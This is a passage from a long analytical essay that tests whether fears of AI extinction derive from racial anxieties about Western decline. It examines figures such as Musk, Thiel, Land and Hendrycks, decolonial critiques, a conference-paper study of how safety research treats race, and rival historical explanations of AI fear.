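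Karp ranks cultures in a 22-point manifesto that he posted for Palantir, drawn from a book he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska. The manifesto states that some cultures "have produced vital advances; others remain dysfunctional and regressive". Vijay Kishor Tiwari and Kaif Siddiqui, two Indian legal scholars writing in The Wire, call this a language of "recolonisation". The manifesto's wording is a good example of the cultural vocabulary that Ali puts near the end of his sequence of rankings.

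However, Karp is not warning about AI. According to Fox Business' *Palantir CEO suggests AI 'bolsters civil liberties'*, he told the same Davos audience that Europe was adopting technology too slowly and falling behind the United States and China. His argument about immigrants also moves from a forecast about AI to a policy on migration, whereas Ali's argument requires a case in which anxiety about migration shaped the forecast. Karp's case shows only that the two concerns appear together.

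### Musk, Thiel, Land and Yarvin

Four well-known men who talk about both their fears for a civilisation and the risks of AI are mostly not especially afraid of AI, though we would expect them to be if one fear fed the other.

Elon Musk has warned about both AI and population decline. *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits his 2014 remark, quoted in the title. He has also called population collapse from low birth rates "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". In 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that empathy was "the fundamental weakness of western civilization", a remark that Dalhousie University's *MAGA’s ‘war on empathy’ might not be original, but it is dangerous* (2025) discusses.

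Musk's fears about AI and about the West haven't risen together. He was likening AI to a demon years before he began to talk about the West in this way. By May 2026 he was endorsing a book by saying that "Western civilization is doomed" unless it overcame its excess of empathy, according to a Reagan Foundation event page. Yet his forecasts for AI that year were mostly cheerful. The Chinese columnist 松涛 (2026), in *马斯克语出惊人，自爆多次精神错乱*, says he predicted such abundance that money might lose its meaning by 2036. The same column notes that in September he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Musk has urged caution while also building AI himself through xAI, which he founded in 2023.

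Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, gave money in the 2000s to the institute where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of AI, but has since turned against such warnings. The decline that troubles him is technological stagnation, and he supports AI largely because he sees so little other progress. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave Yudkowsky as an example. Thiel used the apocalyptic vocabulary that Ali traces to the Crusades, but he aimed it at people who warn about AI. The Wire also quotes him on using technology to change the world "without constantly having to convince people and beg people". That remark is a good reason to distrust him with power, but it doesn't express a fear of machines or migrants.

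Nick Land, a British philosopher, is a founding figure of accelerationism, the view that technology and capitalism should speed up whatever they do to people. In his 2014 blog post "IQ Shredders", he considers the argument that rich cities such as Singapore attract clever people who then have too few children. He writes that the most hard-core capitalist response would be to turn the human species into intelligent machinery "as fast as possible, before the whole process goes down in flames".

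This is the most direct statement of the link by any of the four, since Land gives a demographic decline as a reason to hurry towards AI. Even if he was being provocative, he still makes the argument. But he describes a decline in clever people rather than white people, and most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, so the worry comes more from eugenics than from white crisis. Land was also enthusiastic about machines before he made this argument, writing with evident relish in 1994 that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

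Curtis Yarvin, an American blogger who influenced Land's later politics, has argued since 2007 that democracy is failing and that a ruler with the powers of a chief executive should replace it. In his essay "There Is No AI Risk", he argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, so a superintelligence would be much less powerful than people fear.

| | Decline he describes | View of AI | Urges |
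|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Low birth rates and too much empathy in the West | Mortal danger and great abundance | Caution and speed |
| Thiel | Technological stagnation | One of the few signs of progress | Speed |
| Land | Clever people having too few children | Successor to humanity | Speed |
| Yarvin | Failing democratic government | Not a serious danger | No special caution |

Four famous men can't establish a tendency, and a survey of engineers would be much better evidence. Still, their views count against the idea that fear of decline turns into fear of AI. They fit Ali's original argument better, because he first proposed that white crisis makes a technological escape attractive, and people who want an escape would want it soon. Of the four, only Land uses a eugenic idea to argue for developing AI quickly, while in Musk, Thiel and Yarvin the two concerns merely occur together.

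### "Suicidal compassion"

Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, urges caution. Many leading AI researchers signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction. The title of Hendrycks's September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, *Suicidal Compassion*, sounds as if it came from the immigration debate, but the essay is about utilitarians who work at AI companies.

Utilitarians of the kind Hendrycks has in mind want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient creatures, with no preference for humans. AIs might be sentient, feel far more pleasure than people do from the same amount of energy, and exist in vast numbers. Maximising total wellbeing could then mean giving them everything and letting humanity die out. In such a world, Hendrycks writes, utilitarianism "may entail a suicidal level of compassion". He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals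 are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior.

The Bulwark's *The Smugness of Anti-Empathy Politics* credits the phrase "suicidal empathy" to Gad Saad, a Canadian professor of marketing, and says Musk got it from him. Saad told Fox News that empathy becomes suicidal when it is excessive or "targets the wrong people in the wrong circumstances". *“Suicidal Empathy” and the False Psychology of Gad Saad*, a critique by the campaign group Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, says he blames it for mass immigration, among other things.

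Hendrycks could easily have met the phrase "suicidal empathy". Saad's book *Suicidal Empathy* came out four months before the essay, and TIME reported in 2023 that Hendrycks had become safety adviser to Musk's xAI. But the body of the essay never mentions Saad, immigration or "suicidal empathy", and no documented link between the two phrases has turned up. Commentators have long called self-destructive policies suicidal, and a writer describing kindness that ends in human extinction would not need Saad to suggest the word. Musk, the person most likely to have passed the phrase on, doesn't share Hendrycks's worry about kindness to machines. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) reports that when Anthropic banned users from being cruel to its models, Musk wrote that "cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok".

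Saad's and Hendrycks's arguments are more alike than their phrases. Both think that a group that cares too much about outsiders may destroy itself. Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarians an "insider threat", and Stoddard called Bolshevism a traitor within the gates. Hendrycks also recommends Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. In 2025, US Vice President JD Vance defended immigration restrictions with a similar ordering that put family first, then neighbours and fellow citizens, and the rest of the world last.

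This is only a resemblance, since philosophers and theologians ranked obligations by closeness many centuries before debates about American immigration, and "insider threat" is a common security term. Hendrycks also denies that Eigenism supports racism, although he needs to explain why a shared race or culture wouldn't count as a connection. The warning doesn't depend on Eigenism, because someone who cares equally about every human can still object to colleagues who would replace them all with happy machines.

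### The race with China

Americans who want faster AI development often cite China as the reason. Kerry McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, argues that this talk revives the "yellow peril", the old Western fear that East Asian peoples would overrun or control the West. She collected American coverage of the "AI arms race" through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023 and found three patterns in it.

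The first is to treat a contest between two governments as a clash between civilisations, much as the political scientist Samuel Huntington did in 1993. The journalist Craig Smith, for instance, traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius, and wrote that Chinese citizens accept controls with "a docility that surprises Western observers". This repeats an old stereotype, and the reasoning is poor because Taiwan has the same Confucian heritage and is a rowdy democracy. The Communist Party is a better explanation for surveillance on the mainland.

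McInerney also argues that Americans described the Japanese in terms similar to those now used for China. This was in the 1980s, when they feared that Japan's technology would overtake their own, though Japan was a democracy and an ally. If two such different states are described in the same way, their conduct can't fully explain it.

The third habit is to treat people of Chinese descent as extensions of the Chinese state. McInerney recalls Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman in Detroit, whom two men beat to death in 1982 after blaming him for the effects of Japanese competition on the car industry. Her recent example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The campaign also spread from espionage to cases with almost any link to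 China. This is stronger evidence of the habit than the 88% figure, because any campaign against spying for China will catch many people with Chinese connections.

McInerney chose the articles she thought relevant and analysed their language, so she can show that the imagery exists but not how common it is. An obvious reply is that rivalry between states needs no racial explanation. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914. The United States raced to build nuclear weapons, first because it feared that Nazi Germany would get them and later because it feared the Soviet Union. China has the world's second-largest economy and announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Washington would worry about any country in that position.

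The reply explains why there is an AI race but not how Americans treat people who resemble the rival. The United States fought both Germany and Japan in the Second World War, but it interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, and only about 11,000 of German ancestry, although far more Americans had German forebears. Pearl Harbor and fear of invasion on the west coast explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Race can therefore affect how a country conducts a rivalry that would exist anyway. McInerney shows that the framing of the AI race resembles the yellow peril, and makes it plausible that this framing was passed down from the panic about Japan. It is credible that the framing affects how Chinese Americans are treated, but much less credible that it affects the AI race itself.

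None of this makes the extinction warning a version of the yellow peril. People who issue that warning tend to oppose the AI race, and in 2015 Hawking and Musk signed an open letter that called a military AI arms race "a bad idea". But yellow peril imagery could make their task harder, because a common objection to slowing down is that China would carry on regardless. That may be true, but anyone who believes it because they imagine the Chinese as devious or docile could reject an agreement that Beijing would have kept. Chinese authorities have also published warnings about losing control of AI. To test for this bias, a researcher could show American officials the same draft treaty and record of compliance, attributed to China in one version and Russia in the other, and ask whether they would sign. Russia's real record with Washington is at least as bad as China's, so if the officials trusted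 China less, its conduct would be unlikely to explain the difference.

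## Whose catastrophe counts as a risk to humanity

Warnings about AI usually describe a risk to "humanity". Critics in Black studies, Indigenous studies and international relations suspect that the word often leaves some people out. If they are right, a writer could discuss AI without expressing any white crisis and still treat some people's disasters as more important than others'. Their criticism is about priorities, so it could be true even if every account of the AI warning's racial origins were false.

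### "Man" and the human

Many of these critics rely on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, Wynter (2003) argues that the West has mistaken one kind of person, the Western, middle-class figure she calls "Man", for the human being in general. She writes that this conception of the human "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself".

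In Wynter's account, medieval Europeans thought of the true human being as a Christian, in contrast to heretics and pagans. Renaissance humanists wanted to free laypeople and the state from the Church's authority, so they redefined the human being as a rational subject of the state. This definition needed a new opposite, and colonisers provided one by classing the peoples of the Americas, and the Africans they enslaved, as irrational. By the nineteenth century Europeans had restated the contrast in biological terms, with Black people at the bottom of a supposed evolutionary scale. Wynter also credits the Renaissance redefinition with making modern science possible, since it let people explain nature without appealing to God.

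People can treat one group as representative of everyone without intending harm. For decades, car makers tested safety mainly with dummies modelled on an average man, so "safe for drivers" meant safe for men.

Wynter wasn't writing about AI. She keeps the idea of humanity but wants people to secure the well-being of the whole species instead of Man's. Somebody who thinks AI might kill everyone can agree with that, so the disagreement is about whether that person counts everyone in practice. Wynter's theory is too broad to settle this. She treats racism, class, climate change and the unequal distribution of resources as facets of one struggle between Man and the human, and anyone who starts from that view will find Man in almost every Western institution.

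### Worlds that have already ended

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte objects in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) to climate stories in which a stable present gives way to a terrible future. Much of what others dread, such as collapsing ecosystems and forced relocation, has already happened to Indigenous peoples under colonialism. Whyte recounts in *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (2019) that the United States forced some Potawatomi in the nineteenth century to move about 1,000 miles from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adapt quickly to a different climate. Whyte also quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse".

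The argument needs adjusting before it applies to AI, because no living people has already gone extinct. But existential risk also includes a permanent loss of control, in which people survive while something else makes the decisions. Whyte describes something close to this. He thinks his ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia, because their descendants live with "dramatically curtailed collective agency". Settlers claimed title to the land, tried to end the Anishinaabe system of seasonal government and dismissed women's leadership. The communities survived, but with worse health, less wealth and less power over their surroundings than their neighbours. A writer who wants to know how people can lose control without dying out could learn more from this history than from Cortés's campaign in Mexico.

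The same history is a reason for caution about calling a catastrophe "permanent". Many settlers expected Indigenous nations to disappear, but a number of those nations have since regained land and legal powers. They could appeal to courts and sympathisers among the people who had defeated them, whereas humans defeated by misaligned machines might have no one to appeal to.

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world is supposed to be ending in popular writing about human extinction and global catastrophe. They argue that these writers are motivated by "the task of securing white futures", and they look instead to futures imagined by Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. However, Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world?*, warn that visions of non-modern futures may not fully account for the violence that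 continues in the modern world.

The dispute with the economist Robin Hanson shows the risk of inferring such a motive. In 2008 Hanson suggested stocking underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would know how to live without industry after a catastrophe. He added that they would have to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully". Mitchell and Chaudhury concluded that he was proposing to imprison and enslave people of colour for the sake of "the future re-generation of whiteness". In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replied that he meant to hire them, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

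Hanson is right about this. "Disciplined" most naturally describes people with self-control, and under his plan the hunter-gatherers' descendants would inherit the Earth. Mitchell and Chaudhury have a better case on a smaller point. Hanson assumes that the survivors would retrace the path from foraging to farming to industry, and in the passage he doesn't consider whether hunter-gatherers with the world to themselves would want to industrialize. He treats one society's history as the path the whole species would follow, which is a fair example of what Wynter means.

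### Extinction includes everyone

People who study extinction answer that it is unlike every other disaster because it kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a well-known version of this argument in 1984, comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and human history might continue for a very long time. More than three-quarters of people live in Asia and Africa, so most of the victims of an AI that killed everyone would not be white.

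When an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but people should still address those issues while they are alive. To choose between that work and preventing extinction, they need to know how likely extinction is and how much a given amount of work would reduce the risk.

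In The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, the guests object that people who think about existential risk assume genocides are less important than mass extinctions. "Less important" could mean less bad or less urgent. Human extinction would be worse than any genocide, since it would destroy every people at once. But stopping a genocide under way may be more urgent than preventing an extinction that may never happen. Critics are right to object when someone concludes that preventing extinction should always come first just because extinction would be worse.

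Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explain how arithmetic can hide this mistake. If we multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people, the result outweighs any harm to people alive now. They call this an "illusion of neutrality", because nobody favours extinction, yet the calculation pushes aside human rights and dignity, which are hard to quantify. This is a good objection to counting the very distant future that way, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on future generations. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A critic would have to dispute the 1%, as Loi and colleagues do. They argue that such figures are experts' personal judgments about something that has never happened.

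A catastrophe that eventually reached everyone could still harm some people first. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) argues that the Asilomar principles, an early set of ethical guidelines for AI, focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of general AI but ignored the fact that conflict zones in developing countries feel such risks first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* gives the example of Kenya, where people fought misinformation wars before today's chatbots existed. If an AI disaster involved wars or failing food supplies before it became global, people in poor countries would probably suffer first, and they might also be the first to notice it.

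### What company frameworks leave out

In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro tried to measure the neglect of racial harm instead of inferring it from theory. They first examined the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish, which list dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do if a model acquires them. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for racial harm, such as a model that systematically disadvantages Black people seeking housing or jobs. They found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review it, while Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

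Under these frameworks, a company may have to delay releasing a model that crosses a threshold, but few companies have promised to do the same over a bad result on a test for racial bias. A company could answer that it deals with discrimination elsewhere, through legal compliance and product testing, and that these frameworks are for dangers that appear as models become more capable. That may justify putting the rules in separate documents, but not making one set less binding.

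### A count of 69,290 papers

For the main part of the study, Silva and Oduro collected the main-programme papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences were on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. After dropping 54 papers without a usable abstract, they had 69,290 left.

A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to classify doubtful cases as ethics or safety, and it kept 8,374 papers. In the second stage, another version of the model read these papers with longer instructions. It removed those in which ethics or safety was only a side issue and coded the remaining 6,408 for methods, harms and race. Before coding how a paper treated race, it had to quote the phrase that supported its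 choice.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 246 (11%) | 3,286 (78%) |
| Mention race | 8 (0.4%) | 442 (10%) |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 (1.8%) |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mention race, six of them only because it is an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for analysing image generators and applies it to bias, and the other uses Indigenous thought to discuss the control of general AI.

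Silva and Oduro had said in advance that growth in race-focused research at the mainstream conferences, alongside safety research, would count against their argument. They found no such growth. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. Only three of the 254 describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. In some of the others, researchers found that safety measures such as toxicity filters and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but presented these findings as ethics.

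To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from another family, repeat the work on samples. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.89 for keeping or dropping a paper and 0.91 for whether the abstract named Black communities. It was only 0.46 for whether ethics or safety was a main concern, although the models agreed on 85% of cases. One of the two researchers then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. All four of the study's errors about naming Black communities were failures to identify papers that did name them.

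### Problems with the count

Silva and Oduro give the zero a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.18%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the interval doesn't allow for mistakes by the model. Gemma checked only 100 of the safety papers that the first model hadn't marked as race-focused. Even if it found no misses among those 100, the miss rate could still be about 3%, which would mean dozens of missed papers. Searching all 2,182 abstracts for "Black" and "African American" would be a simple further check.

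The models also read only titles and abstracts. A paper that tests whether a chatbot produces racist abuse may refer only to "harmful content" in its abstract and discuss race in the body.

The definition of safety matters more. Silva and Oduro told the model to assign most research on social bias in language models to ethics. They admit that the separation of race from safety is therefore "partly true by construction". They offer three measures that they say don't depend on the labels, but one of them, how often safety papers mention race, depends on which papers the model labelled as safety. The other two, the vocabulary of race-focused papers and where those papers appeared, are better. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had used a broader definition of safety. Silva and Oduro's model put only 27% of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety in that category.

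The model never coded race in the roughly 61,000 papers it classed as reliability or general machine learning. These could include a study of why face recognition fails more often on darker skin. Nearly all of these papers come from mainstream conferences, so including them would probably make race research look less concentrated at the ethics conferences.

Most of the safety papers aren't about catastrophe either. Of these papers, 72% are about how models work internally, attempts to make models misbehave, or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, fall into the four categories closest to catastrophic risk: control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological weapons. The study excludes reports, preprints and essays, where people who warn about extinction often publish, so its results are much better evidence about conference research labelled "safety" than about extinction warnings.

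A paper about how a model stores facts may have no reason to mention people at all, which partly explains why so few safety papers mention race. But even if all eight that do were among the 246 safety papers that mention harm to people, only about 3% of that group would mention race, compared with 10% of all ethics papers. The definition of safety could explain the rest of the gap.

Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on "whose harm is at stake", not on how severe the harm is. But they didn't measure severity or code for gender, age or disability. If safety papers mention women and disabled people as rarely as they mention Black people, the field neglects social harm in general, but if they mention those groups much more often, the charge of anti-Blackness becomes far stronger. The finding about African American English doesn't depend on these counts,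 because it concerns harm that safety measures cause.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. A former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asking why we shouldn't care about both. The editorial's advice makes most sense if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

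Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic (extinction, immediate harms or benefits), while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

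The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Participants' rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
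| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, on most measures, no less worried about present harms. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051). The drop did not recur in Study 3, which had a larger sample but no British participants. In all groups, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

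This is good evidence against the idea that extinction stories simply push other concerns out of people's minds. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A reader can rate both dangers at 9 out of 10, but a foundation that spends money on one has less to spend on the other. The experiments also grouped racial bias with other immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

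Silva and Oduro's figures provide some evidence, though only for academic conferences. The number of race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers rose from about 0.24% to 0.34%, while safety research was also growing quickly. Race research might have grown even more without competition from safety, but safety didn't displace it. Grants and regulators' time are scarcer than places at a growing conference, so they are a better place to look first for evidence of distraction.

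Such a researcher would still have to establish what caused what. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. It suggests, as a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made more people worry about extinction.

### Neglect and racial origin

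Silva and Oduro argue that safety researchers neglect racial harm and that this is "not an accident", citing Gebru and Torres's thesis that the movement has roots in eugenics. But the count describes what researchers publish now, and several histories could have produced the same result.

An automated test is cheap and gives a number within hours, whereas an audit of a working system needs access, time and willing participants. Machine learning conferences reward automated tests, and researchers who study racism already had their own conferences. These incentives could lead safety research to neglect racial and ethnic minorities even if no eugenicist had ever influenced the field. Researchers could test the eugenic explanation by comparing safety papers by people close to the movements Gebru and Torres describe with those by people unconnected to them, including engineers in China. If both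 groups neglect minorities equally, the history of those movements doesn't explain the neglect.

A racist origin doesn't guarantee neglect either. Galton developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression while studying heredity, and researchers now use them to expose racial discrimination.

Safety researchers could be right about misaligned AI even if they neglect racism, just as a doctor can be right about cancer while knowing little about heart disease. The neglect would still be a good reason to object if they claimed to speak for everyone's safety.

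### Decolonial proposals

Two of the three authors of *Decolonial AI*, Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, worked at DeepMind, a company that also studies how people might lose control of AI. Mohamed and colleagues use "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways in which algorithms extend colonial patterns of power, for instance in who supplies cheap labour and whose values guide a system's design. They recommend three tactics:

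- Engineers should examine the assumptions built into their technical work, a habit the article calls "critical technical practice".
- Those at the centres of power should learn from people at the margins instead of only teaching them.
- Researchers and affected people should form political communities that can act together.

They also warn against dividing the world too neatly into the powerful and the oppressed, or claiming to speak for the latter.

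In *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, Mollema (2024) draws on the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe to make the more radical argument that decolonising AI means abolishing the political, ecological and epistemic borders it creates or reinforces. Mollema worries that reformers will borrow the language of decolonisation and drop its revolutionary aims. That may well happen, but an engineer could at least start on the DeepMind group's tactics right away, whereas it's hard to know how anyone would tell that an epistemic border had gone.

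One of the DeepMind group's examples suggests that racial harm and misalignment needn't belong to separate fields. Hospitals in the United States selected patients for extra care using a program that measured need by how much had been spent on each patient's health care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill the Black patients were, and many of them were denied help. The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients but used a program designed to predict costs, which is the kind of mistaken purpose that Wiener warned about in 1960. Because the program predicted costs well, a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Doctors and patients in the clinics where people were denied extra care would have had a better chance of noticing it.

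## Rival explanations of the fear of AI

At least five other explanations of the fear of AI don't depend on Stoddard or Joachim of Fiore: Christianity, the science of extinction and the atomic bomb, arguments among computer scientists, the interests of AI companies, and the behavior of AI systems. Several of these can be true at once. But they predict different things about who would be afraid and when, so polls and dates can help to choose between them.

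| Explanation | Who should be most alarmed | When alarm should rise |
|---|---|---|
| White crisis | People with the most invested in white dominance | When that dominance seems under threat |
| Christianity made secular | People from cultures that expect an apocalypse | During wider social upheaval |
| Extinction science and nuclear weapons | Scientists, and people who grew up fearing nuclear war | After discoveries or weapons that make extinction imaginable |
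| Reasoning about computers | Anyone who follows the argument | When machines seem close to human ability |
| Commercial or political advantage | Whoever gains from sounding alarmed | When companies want investment or governments want influence |
| What AI systems do | People who study or work with them | After failures and jumps in ability |

### Apocalypse without God

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a contest essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, extends Geraci's account of Apocalyptic AI from people who look forward to the machines to people who dread them. The essay compares three groups of forecasters. Evangelical Christians rely on scripture, which has a poor record of predicting the end of the world. Climate scientists have a good record. In one assessment of 17 older models, all correctly projected warming and ten also got the rate about right. AI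 researchers have repeatedly overpromised. A British report of 1973 described widespread disappointment in the field, and Japan's $850 million Fifth Generation project fizzled out in 1992. The essay concludes that AI forecasters are more like the evangelicals than the climate scientists, and that Toby Ord was therefore wrong to give AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century and climate change only 0.1%.

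It is reasonable to judge a prophecy by its track record, but past failed predictions about AI are weaker evidence than they used to be. Preachers who set a date for the end of the world usually have to postpone it, while AI researchers have recently moved their date closer. In a 2022 survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by about 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. The earlier predictions also failed because they were too optimistic about progress. That a researcher wrongly promised a thinking machine by 1980 is little evidence about whether such a machine would be dangerous.

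If the religious explanation is right, people who expect a religious apocalypse might be more inclined to expect AI to cause human extinction. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In the South, 17% chose a religious apocalypse and 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 3% and 25% in the Northeast. These regional differences count against the simple version of the explanation, but only 200 of the respondents lived in the Northeast, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose both causes.

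A defender could reply that the theory is about people who no longer believe in Christianity but still expect events to follow the Christian story. That would fit the Northeast, but it would fit any other secular region of a once-Christian country equally well. A finding that former believers fear AI more than people who grew up without religion would be better evidence.

Ali's account includes Geraci's religious one, because Ali thinks race entered AI apocalypticism along with Christianity. Evidence for Christian influence therefore can't favour Ali's account over Geraci's.

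### Extinction and the atomic bomb

Moynihan's book *X-Risk* (2020) explains the fear through the history of science. It argues that for most of European history, people could imagine the end of the world but not extinction in the modern sense. They assumed that the universe would always be full of life and value, so anything that vanished here would come back or already existed on another planet. Naturalists undermined this assumption in the 1790s, when Georges Cuvier showed that mammoths were a distinct species that had died out, which meant that humans could die out too. Butler's 1863 letter fits this history because he took Darwin's account of how species displace one another and counted machines among the species.

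Settlers in Butler's New Zealand used this science to predict that Māori would die out, so it was not free of race. But Moynihan's history explains why the fear of extinction is so recent when the fear of an apocalypse is ancient, and Ali's does not.

The atomic bomb added a human cause of extinction. Before the first test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project had calculated whether the explosion might set the atmosphere alight. Ten years later, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that a war with hydrogen bombs could end the human race, and the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa signed the warning with them. People who are alarmed about AI still follow this model, in which scientists speak out about their own work, collect signatures and ask for treaties. The 2023 statement on extinction listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Wiener, in his 1960 article, imagined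 a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons.

The evidence that fear of AI came from fear of the bomb supports a claim of transmission, one of the four levels of claim. No one has shown as much for the white crisis explanation. But the idea of a weapon with its own aims could not have come from the bomb.

Growing up under the threat of nuclear war doesn't seem to make people more afraid of AI. In YouGov's August poll, 21% of people under 30 chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% of those 65 and over. But when YouGov (2025) asked directly about extinction from AI that March, 35% of the older group were concerned, compared with 27% of the younger group. Because the age difference reversed within five months, it is weak evidence. Nuclear war was still the most common choice in August, at 55%, compared with 16% for AI.

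### Good's last invention

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war, gave an argument for Turing's expectation that machines would take control. He made it in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which most writers date to 1965 (Geraci and Robinson say 1966).

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
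2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
4. The first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step is the weak point, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. A machine twice as clever as its designer could face a problem four times as difficult. The argument doesn't depend on who makes it, so if reasoning of this kind produced the fear, people of any background who follow it should be about equally worried.

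Good was hopeful at first, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. By 1998 he still held to his argument but had changed his mind about what governments would do. In an autobiographical note that year, he suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

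The backgrounds of these early writers also fit poorly with a racial explanation. Good came from a Polish Jewish family in London, and Wiener's father was a Jewish immigrant to the United States. Stoddard and Grant counted such families among the threats to white civilisation. By the 1960s most Americans and Britons probably regarded Jews as white, so Ali could still place both men above his line, but they are unlikely to have passed on Stoddard's alarm.

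Turing had also anticipated part of Cave's theory that clever people have the most to lose from cleverer machines. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, he suggested that intellectuals are especially inclined to base human superiority on the power of thinking, but he was explaining why they refused to believe that machines could think. Wounded pride doesn't explain much about the fear of AI if it can lead to denial just as easily.

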